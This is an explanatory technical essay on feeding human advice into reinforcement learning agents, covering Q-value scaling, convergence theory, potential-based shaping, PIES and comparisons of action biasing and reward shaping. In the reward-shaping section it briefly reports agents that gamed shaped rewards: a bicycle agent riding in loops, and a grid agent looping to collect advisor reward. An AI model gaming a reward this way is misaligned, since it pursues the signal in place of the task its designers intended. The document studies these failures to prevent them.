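Training a language model depends only on the differences between its scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A Q-value of zero, however, means no further reward, so Q-values won't all drift up or down for no reason. Scaling them is risky when the multipliers are reused on a task with different rewards, or when the Q-table starts at a value other than zero.

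### Alternatives to multiplying the values

The simplest alternative to scaling is to add or subtract a fixed amount. This works on zeros and negative values. Shifting every Q-value by the same amount beforehand doesn't change the outcome, because Y still overtakes Z whenever it gains more than 2 points on Z. *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2019) describes one example, heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which adds a term based on prior knowledge of the task when choosing actions and otherwise learns like ordinary Q-learning.

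The drawback of adding a constant is that someone has to choose an amount that suits the size of the rewards. If the simulation's reward formula had a factor of 200 where it now has 20, all the Q-values would be ten times larger. Multipliers would still change the greedy action in the same cases. Adding 3 to Y, however, would make little difference when the values are 30 and 50, though it is enough to change the choice when they are 3 and 5. Probably the best feature of multiplication is that an advisor can say "slightly" without knowing how large the rewards are.

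A second alternative tries to keep this feature while removing the effect of shifts. The system multiplies only the part of each Q-value that lies above the lowest value in the state:

Q′(s, a) = Q_min(s) + m × (Q(s, a) − Q_min(s))

This rule fails in the three-axis example. Y has the lowest value, so its part above the minimum is 0 and doubling that part changes nothing. X and Z fall to 3.75 and 3.8, and Z is still the greedy action. Just as plain scaling has no effect on a Q-value of zero, this rule has no effect on whichever action currently has the lowest value, which is often the one the advisor wants to promote.

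A designer could measure from the lowest total the task allows instead of the lowest current value. In the bag task that total is 0, so the result is ordinary multiplication. In Pac-Man it is about −500, so actions worth 10 and 20 would both lie more than 500 points above it. A slight increase would raise the first from 10 to about 138 and outweigh any difference the agent had learned.

The third alternative is to multiply the actions' probabilities and then divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2026) shows that multiplying an option's probability by R is the same as adding T log R to its score, where T is the temperature. The division doesn't change this, because any amount added to all the scores cancels out. At a temperature of 1, doubling the probability of Y before the division is like adding about 0.69 to its Q-value,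 whatever that value is.

The next table shows the softmax probability of Y, which starts at 9% in every case, after each of the same three commands under each rule. The additive rule uses arbitrary amounts of −0.5 for X, +2 for Y and −2 for Z.

| Rule | Values 4, 3, 5 | All values 8 lower | All values 10 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the Q-values | 94% | 0.01% | almost 100% |
| Add a fixed amount | 74% | 74% | 74% |
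| Multiply the part above the lowest value | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Multiply the probabilities | 29% | 29% | 29% |

Multiplying the probabilities changes the agent's choices much less than multiplying the Q-values by the same numbers. Z remains the most likely choice, at 42%. This difference is easy to miss because the literature often groups the two kinds of methods together. *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors* (2019), for example, lists the 2010 paper by Kartoun, Stern and Edan under policy shaping, next to methods that combine probabilities.

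Cederborg and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with 26 volunteers, who labelled Pac-Man's moves "correct" or "bad". The program turned these labels into a probability that each action was good, on the assumption that people are right 70% of the time. If an action has one more "correct" label than "bad", the probability is 0.7, and if it has three more, the probability is 0.93. The program then multiplied the agent's softmax probabilities by these probabilities. The average score over 1,000 games rose from 426 without advice to 462 with it on one board, and from 354 to 413 on another. They did not try scaling the Q-values, but their result shows that multiplying the probabilities can help in a game where many rewards are negative.

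With epsilon-greedy choice, this rule can give advice too much weight. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) considers a choice between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, with advice that gives the worse action a probability of 99%. However much the agent learns, the probability it gives the better action before advice can't exceed 1 − ε. If that probability is 90%, multiplying the two sets of probabilities makes the agent take the worse action about 92% of the time.

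Hollows proposes another rule for language models: multiplying the logarithms of the probabilities. This rule is also unaffected by shifts, but it hardly changes a token whose probability is close to 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. On four of seven models, it could not suppress repetition as strongly as the usual penalty does at θ = 1.15 or above. Any rule that multiplies a quantity leaves some value unchanged, and a designer can only choose which value that is. Adding a fixed amount changes every value, but the designer has to know roughly how large the values are to choose the amount.

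### What a group command can and can't express

Grouping saves the advisor a lot of work. With six settings, the advisor can scale all 108 entries in the simulated Q-table, including those for positions the arm has rarely visited. Without grouping, the advisor would have to comment on one state and action at a time, either waiting for each situation to arise or working through a list.

The drawback is that the advisor can't distinguish between cases within a group. Suppose action X has a Q-value of 4 and action Y a Q-value of 3 in each of two states, but Y is really the better action in the first state and X in the second. If the same two controls cover both states, any setting that raises Y above X in the first state also does so in the second. To advise Y in the first state and X in the second, the advisor needs separate controls for the two states, and each further distinction requires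 more controls.

The repetition penalty amounts to a group command against every token that has already appeared, and it can do serious harm. Hollows had a model fill in data in JSON, which uses the same brackets, commas and quotation marks repeatedly. Without a penalty, 97% of the results were valid. At θ = 1.1, 95.5% were valid, but at θ = 1.3 only 23% were. The penalty was meant to stop pointless repetition, but it also suppressed the repetition that the format required. It did little harm at θ = 1.1 because few of the required tokens had a runner-up close enough to overtake them.

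A group can also be a stretch of a robot's recorded behaviour rather than a kind of movement. In a method by Argall and colleagues, which Najar and Chetouani describe, a teacher selects the stretch on a screen and applies a predefined numerical operation to all the state-action pairs in it. The teacher can then correct one part of a movement without affecting similar movements elsewhere.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) groups actions by where they lead. When an advisor judges a state to be good or bad, the program adjusts the agent's policy in the neighbouring states that can lead to it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. On a grid, a favourable judgement of one square could make "right" more likely in the square to its left and "up" more likely in the square below. A single piece of advice can therefore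 recommend different actions in different places, which the bag-shaking controls can't do. But the advisor has to judge particular states, whereas the bag-shaking robot's advisor only had to judge a kind of movement.

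## How long does the advice last, and does it change the final policy?

Multiplying Q-values changes the agent's estimates but not the rewards it receives, so later updates move the estimates back towards the values those rewards support. Under the right conditions, an agent that keeps learning ends up with the same Q-values it would have reached without advice. Real robots rarely meet all of these conditions, and when they don't, advice can permanently change the policy.

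### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-values of a tabular agent converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values, written Q\*. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each pair, and rewards that stay within fixed bounds. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must also satisfy

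Σ αᵢ = ∞  and  Σ αᵢ² < ∞

where αᵢ is the step size at the i-th update of that entry. The first condition lets the agent correct any starting error, however large. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation in the rewards to average out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both.

None of these conditions restricts the starting table, so Q-learning converges after any finite number of stored changes. Suppose the advisor gives the last command at step 5,000. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner whose starting table contains scaled values. Dropping the first 5,000 steps from the two sums leaves the first infinite and the second finite, so the Q-values still converge to Q\*, even if every command was wrong.

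The proof uses a stack of cards to show how the advice loses its influence. Each card records one of the agent's experiences, with the newest on top, and a card at the bottom lists the starting Q-values. To estimate the value of an action in a state, a searcher looks down from the top for a card that matches both, and at each match flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the searcher collects the reward on the card and continues from the state that followed, using only the cards below. On tails, the searcher keeps looking for a match. A search that reaches the bottom collects the starting Q-value. If the searcher always picks the best actions, the average discounted total is exactly the agent's current Q-value.

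A stored change replaces everything below a certain point in the stack with a new bottom card. As the agent adds more cards, searches become less likely to reach that card.

### Whether the guarantee extends to Q(λ)

The bag-shaking robot learns with eligibility traces, which update Q-values using rewards from several steps. Watkins and Dayan warned that their theorem does not extend trivially to such updates. *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) gave the first convergence proof for Watkins's Q(λ) 24 years later. The proof also holds for any starting Q-table. Besides the conditions on visits and step sizes, it requires episode lengths that don't vary too much and a technical condition on exploration that epsilon-greedy choice satisfies even if ε never shrinks.

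For a version without Watkins's resets after non-greedy actions, Munos and colleagues cite a guarantee only for

λ < (1 − γ) / (2γ)

With γ = 0.95 the limit on λ is about 0.026, far below the 0.75 in DBbun's simulation. An agent with λ = 0.75 and no resets might still converge, but this result doesn't guarantee it. Whether CQ(λ) has the guarantee therefore depends on whether it resets traces after an exploratory move. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Watkins's Q(λ), which resets them, often learns more slowly than Peng's Q(λ), which doesn't reset them but has some bias.

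Sarsa needs a stricter condition on exploration because its targets depend on the actions the agent actually takes. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a convergence proof for such a method has to specify the exploration in more detail. Usually, the agent must never stop exploring but must explore less and less, so that its policy becomes greedy in the limit.

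### Conditions that practical systems break

The most serious failure is that the agent stops exploring. In DBbun's simulation, exploration ends well before the requests for help do, so for much of the advice period the simulated advisor rescales the values of an agent that takes only its greedy action.

A constant step size also breaks the theorem's conditions, since the sum of α² is then infinite. The Q-values never settle. If an entry's targets vary randomly around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of σ, the entry itself ends up varying around that mean with a standard deviation of

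σ √(α / (2 − α))

which is about 0.10σ for α = 0.02. Two actions of nearly equal value may keep changing places. But a constant step size does not preserve the advice. *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) proves a similar pattern for Q-trace, a related multi-step method: the error due to the starting values shrinks geometrically, while an error due to randomness remains, roughly in proportion to the step size.

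Finally, the advice may never end, because bad luck occasionally takes even a well-trained robot below the threshold. Without DBbun's cap on requests, the robot would keep asking for help as long as it ran.

### How fast a distortion fades

Let T be the target for some entry, and suppose that T stays fixed. One update gives

Q_new − T = (1 − α)(Q − T)

so the distance from the target shrinks by the factor 1 − α each time. With α = 0.02 it halves in about 34 updates and falls to 1% of its original size in 228. If an advisor doubles a correct Q-value of 4, it is back to about 6 after 34 updates.

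Advice can also change the target, because the agent computes the target from its own Q-values. Suppose the arm swings back and forth between two opposite points on the Y axis, and each swing earns 0.2 on average. With γ = 0.95, the true Q-value of each swing is 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4. The advisor doubles both to 8. Each swing's target now includes the other's inflated value, so it is 0.2 + 0.95 × 8 = 7.8, and with α = 0.02 one update lowers the entry only from 8 to 7.996.

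If both entries are too high by D, the target is too high by γD, and one update of each leaves a distortion of

D + α(γD − D) = [1 − α(1 − γ)] D

The factor is now 0.999, and the distortion takes about 693 updates of each entry to halve, 20 times as long as with a fixed target. This calculation assumes the agent updates both states equally often, keeps the opposite swing as its greedy action in both, and uses no traces. It also assumes the swinging never ends. In a real episode, the last swing's target includes no future value, so the distortion fades somewhat faster.

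Traces help too, because they bring more real rewards into each update. Munos and colleagues give a formula for how much of an error survives in the target. For λ = 0.75 and traces that the agent never resets, it gives 0.83 of the error in place of 0.95. The table shows the resulting half-lives for the simulation's normal step size and for the larger one it uses in advised episodes:

| Updates of each entry needed to halve a distortion | α = 0.02 | α = 0.07 |
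|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 34 | 10 |
| Two opposite swings, no traces | 693 | 198 |
| Two opposite swings, λ = 0.75 | 199 | 57 |

An episode of 50 steps spent entirely on these two swings would update each entry 25 times. At the normal step size, the distortion would halve in between one and two episodes with a fixed target, about 8 episodes with traces, and about 28 episodes without traces. The larger step size in advised episodes makes the advice wear off about three and a half times as fast.

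The effect of repeating a command depends on how the interval between repetitions compares with these half-lives. With a fixed target and α = 0.02, doubling an entry every 100 updates does little harm, because the entry returns to about 1.2 times its true value before each new command. If fewer than 35 updates separate the commands, the entry grows without limit. For the two opposite swings without traces, the commands would have to be nearly 700 updates apart to prevent this growth.

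Shrinking step sizes, which the theorem requires, make late advice last longer. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a distortion that enters after N updates takes about N more updates to halve. Advice given after 10 updates of an entry loses half its effect in about 11 more, while advice given after 1,000 takes about 1,000 more. A designer who follows the theorem closely may therefore wait a very long time for the effects of late, mistaken advice to disappear.

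### Why lowering an action is riskier than raising it

These half-lives are measured in updates to the distorted entry, and an agent updates an entry only when it tries that action. Wrongly raising a Q-value therefore has very different consequences from wrongly lowering it.

In the earlier example, the arm is at the centre, with Q-values of 4 for X, 3 for Y and 5 for Z. Suppose these values are correct and do not depend on the rest of the table. If the advisor mistakenly doubles Y to 6, a purely greedy agent starts moving along Y. Each move gives a worse result than estimated, so the estimate falls, dropping below 5 after 21 updates at α = 0.02. The agent then goes back to Z, having made 21 poor moves.

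If the advisor mistakenly makes a significant decrease to Z, the agent's estimate for Z falls to 2 and the agent switches to X. The rewards from X match its estimate, so the agent keeps choosing X, which is worth 4, even though Z is worth 5. Even a slight decrease, which lowers the estimate for Z to 3.75, has this result unless random variation in the rewards pushes the estimate for X below 3.75.

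Exploration corrects Z's lowered Q-value, but slowly. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the agent tries Z on one in 30 visits to the centre. After a significant decrease, Z's Q-value takes 55 tries to rise back above 4, or about 1,650 visits. After a slight decrease, it takes 12 tries, or about 360 visits.

Combining the two kinds of command can be worse than using either alone. The simulated advisor's settings would change these values to 3 for X, 6 for Y and 2 for Z. The estimate for Y then falls back towards its true value of 3, but the estimate for X is now 3 instead of 4, so a greedy agent would keep choosing Y, the worst of the three moves, until chance pushed its estimate below X's.

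A similar asymmetry appears in research on starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, discusses tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the Q-values start below their true values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the Q-value of an action drops when the result is worse than predicted, and the agent then tries another.

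This is a reason for a supervisor to prefer "increase Y" to "decrease X and Z" when both would make Y the greedy action, and for the designer to keep some exploration after the last command.

### Same policy, equally good policy or worse policy

Advice can affect how an agent learns without changing its final policy. In that case, the agent reaches the policy it would have found alone, but sooner if the advice was good and later if it was bad. The results from the physical arm are consistent with this.

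The agent can also end up with a different policy that is just as good. Watkins and Dayan note that the optimal Q-values are unique but that several policies may be optimal. If a bag empties equally well along X and along Y, an early command to increase Y gives the agent more practice with Y, and it may keep choosing Y. The supervisor can't rely on this, because with a constant step size and continued exploration, random variation may later lead the agent to switch to X.

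Advice can make the final policy permanently worse only if some condition of the theorem fails, for example if the robot stops exploring before it has corrected a lowered value. A robot that stops exploring too soon can also benefit from advice, since a timely command can permanently free it from a poor policy. A lasting improvement from advice therefore usually means that the robot's own exploration was inadequate.

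### Stored changes as a form of reward shaping

Reward shaping seems at first like a different and more dangerous way to use advice, since the agent receives extra reward for as long as the shaping continues. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress towards it, and learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly.

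Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. Suppose the outer points on the Y axis have a potential of 2 and the centre has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.95, moving from the centre to Y earns an extra 1.9 points, and moving back costs 2. The cost comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 1.9, and the round trip earns nothing.

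Along any path the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards is −Φ(s), where s is the path's first state. (If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero.) This changes the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

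Wiewiora showed that this kind of shaping is equivalent to changing the starting Q-table. Instead of giving an agent the extra rewards, the designer can raise its starting Q-values by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The same potentials then enter the agent's updates through the Q-values rather than the reward, so if it and a shaped agent have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step. The two agents also choose actions in the same way, provided that they choose by the differences between Q-values within a state, as greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax agents do. The result extends to Sarsa and to versions with eligibility traces, and Wiewiora concluded that the designer of a tabular agent should set the starting values and leave the rewards alone.

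Adding the same amount to every action in a state says nothing about which action to take there. It only makes the state more attractive from elsewhere. The bag-shaking controls need potentials that differ between actions, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced. In their look-ahead advice, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

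where a′ is the next action. Used alone, this formula can have the opposite of the intended effect. If a designer gives a recommended action a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0, taking the recommended action usually earns an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To correct for this, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

With that correction, the algebra behind Wiewiora's equivalence applies again, and it covers scaling. A single stored multiplication by m has the same effect as look-ahead advice with the potential

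Φ(s, a) = (m − 1) Q(s, a)

for each pair in the action group, where Q(s, a) is the value just before the command. Doubling a Q-value of 3 corresponds to a potential of 3, and multiplying a Q-value of 5 by 0.40 corresponds to a potential of −3. Stored scaling thus belongs to a family of methods that leave the best policy unchanged, although the agent still needs enough exploration to find it.

### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

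An advisor may know that moving right is good without knowing what potential each state and action should have. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to work out the potentials automatically. The advisor gives an ordinary reward for behaviour they approve of. The agent learns a second table, Φ, from the negative of this reward, and uses the changing values of Φ as potentials in the look-ahead formula. Once Φ has converged, the extra reward equals, on average, the advisor's reward.

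They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right within 10,000 steps. The advisor's reward was 1 for every move right or down. When the agent simply added this to its normal reward, its performance got worse over 100 episodes because it found a loop that collected the advisor's reward. With potential-based advice, it learned significantly faster than without advice.

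They also used a cart-pole task, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was to push towards the side on which the pole was leaning. The table gives the average length of an episode over the whole of training, in steps:

| Method | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Advisor's reward simply added | 6,821 | 3,405 |
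| Potential-based advice | 9,181 | 5,228 |

Potential-based advice did best in both comparisons, though much of its lead over the unadvised agent depended on choosing a suitable discount factor. A later demonstration by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, also used potential-based shaping to let people advise an agent learning to play a Mario game.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues believed that the method could never change the best policy. By their derivation, the shaped Q-values differed from the true ones only by the starting potentials, Φ₀. So if Φ started at zero, the agent could choose actions by its Q-values without correcting them.

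### The flaw and the remedy

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is wrong. (Harutyunyan was one of them.) The original derivation holds only for the first state and action the agent visits. At a later time t the potentials cancel down to the current value Φₜ, so

shaped Q(s, a) = true Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

By then Φₜ is no longer zero, and it differs between actions. The original paper's results hint at the problem. If the extra reward ends up equal to the advisor's reward on average, the agent is in effect adding an arbitrary reward to its own, which Ng and colleagues had shown can change the best policy. Because the extra reward keeps arriving, its influence doesn't fade as the effect of a single stored change to the table does.

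The earlier experiments had missed the flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid, with an advisor who rewarded moves away from the goal. The task had a reward of 1 at the goal, a limit of 100 steps, and γ = 0.3. Over 50 runs, the Sarsa agent with potential-based advice did not converge to the best policy. Raising the initial ε from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help.

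They first tried to fix the method by adding Φₜ back whenever the agent chose an action. The agent then found the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the advisor rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction the agent adds at each choice is more negative than the potentials that shaped its earlier rewards, which makes the advised actions look worse than they should.

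Their remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the rewards and the Q-table altogether. The agent learns its Q-values from the task's reward alone and keeps a separate table Φ for the advice. It takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξ Φ(s, a)

where the minus sign is there because Φ learns from the negative of the advisor's reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. With C = 50, the advice has half its initial weight in the 26th episode and none from the 51st. After that the agent chooses by Q-values that contain no advice, and it can converge to the best policy under the usual conditions for Sarsa.

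| Method | With good advice | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based advice | Faster than no advice | Does not reach the best policy |
| Corrected version | Slower than no advice | Reaches the best policy |
| PIES | Faster than no advice | Reaches the best policy |

The gain from PIES was small in the 2 × 2 grid, which an agent without advice also learns in a few episodes. It was clearer in the 20 × 20 grid over 50 runs and in a cart-pole task over 30 runs, though the advice was good in both. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents PIES as the solution to the flaw.

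The choice of C weakens these results somewhat. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values and kept the best for each case, which in the 2 × 2 grid was 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. Choosing C this way requires knowing whether the advice is good, and a designer who knew that would have little need for the method. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the related objection that, with a fixed schedule, the agent may waste time on bad advice or lose good advice too early.

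Removing the advice does not help if the agent has already stopped exploring. Bad advice can keep an agent from trying an action for the whole advised period, so the action's Q-value stays at zero while the others rise. A greedy agent still won't choose that action when ξ reaches zero. For the bag-shaking robot, a designer could imitate PIES by gradually lowering a multiplier from 2.00 to 1.00 and applying it only when the arm chooses a swing. However, ε would have to stay above zero for some time after the multiplier reached 1.00.

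## Is it better to change the stored values or only the choice of action?

An advisor's multipliers can change the Q-table itself or only the choice of the next action, which is called action biasing. Both methods lead to the same first choice, but their effects differ once the agent learns from the result.

Suppose again that the arm is at the centre, with Q-values of 4 for X, 3 for Y and 5 for Z. The step size is 0.07, the arm no longer explores, and any value the advisor leaves alone is correct. The table follows three commands under each version:

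| Command and true value | Stored change | Action biasing |
|---|---|---|
| Y doubled, really worth 8 | Entry climbs from 6 towards 8, and the arm stays with Y | Entry climbs from 3 and passes Z's after 8 moves; if the advice ends sooner, the arm returns to Z |
| Y doubled, really worth 3 | Entry falls from 6, and the arm returns to Z after 6 moves | Arm stays with Y until the advice ends, then returns to Z at once |
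| Z multiplied by 0.40, really worth 5 | Arm switches to X and stays there | Arm uses X until the advice ends, then returns to Z |

A stored increase wears off by itself, but action biasing lasts as long as the program keeps applying the multiplier, so the designer has to decide when to end it. Good advice has no lasting effect if the biasing ends too early, and the arm keeps making poor moves if it ends too late.

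In return, action biasing can't erase what the agent has learned. Z's stored value stays at 5 even after a mistaken decrease. Repeated commands don't compound either, because the multiplier stays at 2.00 however often the advisor chooses it, and "keep current" can restore it to exactly 1.

### Four ways to add human approval

Most of the experimental evidence on this choice comes from methods that add a number instead of multiplying by one. In this research, an advisor watches the agent and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove, and a program fits a model of approval, Ĥ(s, a), to these signals. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) names four ways to use the model, each with a weight β.

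The last column of the table shows the result of each method for one invented update. The arm moves from the centre to the Y axis, receives a reward of 1 and then makes a swing with a Q-value of 4. The stored Q-value of the first move is 3, the weighted approval βĤ is 3 for both moves, γ is 0.95 and α is 0.1.

| Method | Rule | Entry after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from R + βĤ instead of R | 3.48 |
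| Q augmentation | Use Q + βĤ in place of Q, both for choosing and for updating | 3.165 |
| Action biasing | Use Q + βĤ for choosing only | 3.18 |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual | 3.18 |

An unadvised agent that made the same two moves would also arrive at 3.18. Action biasing and control sharing affect which experiences the agent has, but not what it learns from each one. Reward shaping raises the stored value because the agent treats approval as part of the task. If β stayed constant and the arm collected the bonus of 3 at every step, its Q-values could be up to 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 too high.

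Q augmentation in effect stores the advice in the Q-values. Because βĤ is fixed, each update changes Q and Q + βĤ by the same amount, so in a table the sum behaves exactly like an ordinary Q-value that had βĤ added before learning began. Knox and Stone note a related equivalence between Q augmentation and look-ahead advice. Comparing Q augmentation with action biasing is therefore close to comparing stored advice with advice used only to choose actions.

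### Eight methods on Mountain Car

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested these four methods and four others on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car near the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one hill. The car receives a reward of −1 at every time step, so an episode's total reward is roughly minus the number of steps.

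The learner was Sarsa(λ), the version of Sarsa with eligibility traces. Because position and speed vary continuously, it estimated Q-values from a set of overlapping features instead of a table. Knox and Stone took two approval models from a set that 19 people had trained, the best performer and one near the middle. They ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes, tried four to six powers of ten as the weight, and kept the best weight.

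They also tried two kinds of starting values. The optimistic start set all Q-values to 0, higher than any real value in this task. The pessimistic start set them to about −120, because a good policy could reach the goal in roughly 120 steps or less. Sarsa(λ) alone earned more with the optimistic start, so they used that as the baseline. The table shows how the eight methods compared with it when they started pessimistically:

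| Method | Total reward over 500 episodes | Reward in the last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, with a shrinking weight | Better | Better |
| Ĥ as an extra input feature | Worse | No improvement |
| Q-values trained in advance to match a multiple of Ĥ | Not consistently better | Better |
| Q augmentation | Better | Better |
| Extra action: "do what Ĥ recommends" | Much worse with the typical model, better with the best | No improvement |
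| Action biasing, with a shrinking weight | Best of the eight | Roughly tied for best |
| Control sharing, with a shrinking probability | Second best | Better |
| Potential-based shaping from the highest Ĥ in each state | Little effect | Marginally better with one model |

Only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than an agent that followed the best approval model. Potential-based shaping probably failed because it used only the highest approval in each state. The advisors' signals seem to have carried information about which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were better to be in.

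The method that trained the Q-values in advance is the closest to changing the stored values, and its results were mixed. Knox and Stone noticed that three of the four weakest methods altered the learning model at the start. They suggested that this may be because they had tuned the learner's settings for the original model and kept them the same for every method, rather than because stored advice is flawed.

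The gains also lasted. In some methods, the weight on the advice shrank by 2% after each episode, to about 13% of its initial value after 100 episodes and 0.03% after 400, so advice had almost no direct influence on the last 100 of the 500 episodes. Knox and Stone then gave Sarsa(λ) alone 1,000 episodes. Its average reward over the last 100 of those was −102.8 from the optimistic start and −98.8 from the pessimistic one. Almost all the methods that had finished ahead of it after 500 episodes were still ahead.

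### Why optimistic values work against advice

Sarsa(λ) by itself did better with optimistic initial Q-values, but nearly every combination with human approval did better with pessimistic ones. Knox and Stone examined the Q-values step by step and found that the advice was making the recommended actions look worse. A Q-value that starts too high can only fall, which happens when the agent tries the action. An agent that follows its advisor tries the recommended actions most, so their values fall first, while the actions the advisor opposes keep their inflated values.

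Suppose three actions have true values of −100, −110 and −130, and their Q-values all start at 0. The advisor recommends the first, and after some practice its Q-value is −60. The other two are still at 0, so the agent prefers them, and it can learn that they are worse only by taking them against the advisor's recommendation. If all three Q-values start at −120 instead, practice raises the Q-value of the recommended action, which soon becomes the highest of the three.

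The bag task favours the pessimistic case, because its rewards are never negative and zero is the lowest reasonable starting value for its Q-table. But a multiplier can't change a zero. A designer who wants low starting values that advice can still scale could set every entry to a small positive number.

### A second task and a range of weights

In 2011, Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods on a second task, Cart Pole, which gives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the approval model. They also repeated the Mountain Car experiment with both earlier models, running each method at least 40 times. To count as fully successful, a method had to beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and an agent that only followed the approval model, in total reward and in reward at the end of a run.

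| Method | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures; beat the approval model only at the end | Full success, but significantly behind the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures; beat the approval model only at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) |

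These results use the best weight for each method, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore also compared how badly each method did at its worst weight, how wide a range of weights was useful, and whether any weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

They concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the update of the Q-values. Q augmentation, which affects both, performed in between. Their explanation is that designers use reward shaping to guide exploration, but it can guide exploration only by first distorting the values. Action biasing guides the agent directly to the recommended actions and lets it learn their true values.

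They then let an advisor step in while the agent was learning from reward, which is closer to the bag-shaking robot. The weight had to adjust itself, since nobody knew in advance when the advice would come. For each feature of a situation, the program kept a number between 0 and 1 that rose when the advisor was training in such situations and decayed otherwise. If e is the list of these numbers and f lists how strongly each feature is present now, the weight is

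β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the entries of f)

where c is the maximum weight. Advice therefore counted most in situations like those in which the advisor had recently trained the agent. For action biasing, c was 100 on Mountain Car, and Ĥ usually lay between −2 and 2. Strong approval could add as much as 200 points, enough to override almost anything the agent had learned, but only for a while.

Each training session took about 8 minutes on Mountain Car and 15 on Cart Pole, and each condition had only three runs. The differences were too uncertain for a test of significance, but both methods did better than Sarsa(λ) without advice in every condition. The smallest margin was for control sharing on Cart Pole when training began after 25 episodes, where it still earned almost twice the reward of Sarsa(λ).

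### How far the finding carries

The sequential experiments used many runs but only three approval models. Repeating a run 40 times with the same model averages out luck in the learning, but it doesn't test whether the ranking would change with another advisor. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, mention a third task, a small simulated ball game called keepaway, in which Sridharan found that action biasing helped. This result supports action biasing, but not the ranking of all four methods.

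The most relevant comparison is also flawed. The weight shrank after every episode in action biasing but stayed constant in Q augmentation, so the two methods differed in more than whether the advice entered the update. Function approximation may also have affected the results. When Q-values share features, one update changes the estimates for many situations, so a distortion can spread in ways it cannot in a table with separate entries.

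In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) later tested the four methods with a different learner, Q-learning, on a small Pac-Man board and on Cart-Pole. They found that the ranking depends on the advisor. When ten volunteers gave the advice, action biasing and control sharing generally did better than the other two on Pac-Man. On Cart-Pole, all four did about equally well, and only slightly better than Q-learning alone.

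Yu and colleagues also simulated advisors who made mistakes. On Cart-Pole, which has two actions, an advisor who spoke at every step and was right half the time made all four methods perform poorly, and control sharing never converged. With error-prone advice, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than the methods that changed rewards or values. These two methods are fast because advice directly affects the agent's choices, but that means mistaken advice does too. Reward shaping and Q augmentation did much worse when the size of the human signal was raised from 10 to 100, even though the advisor made few errors.

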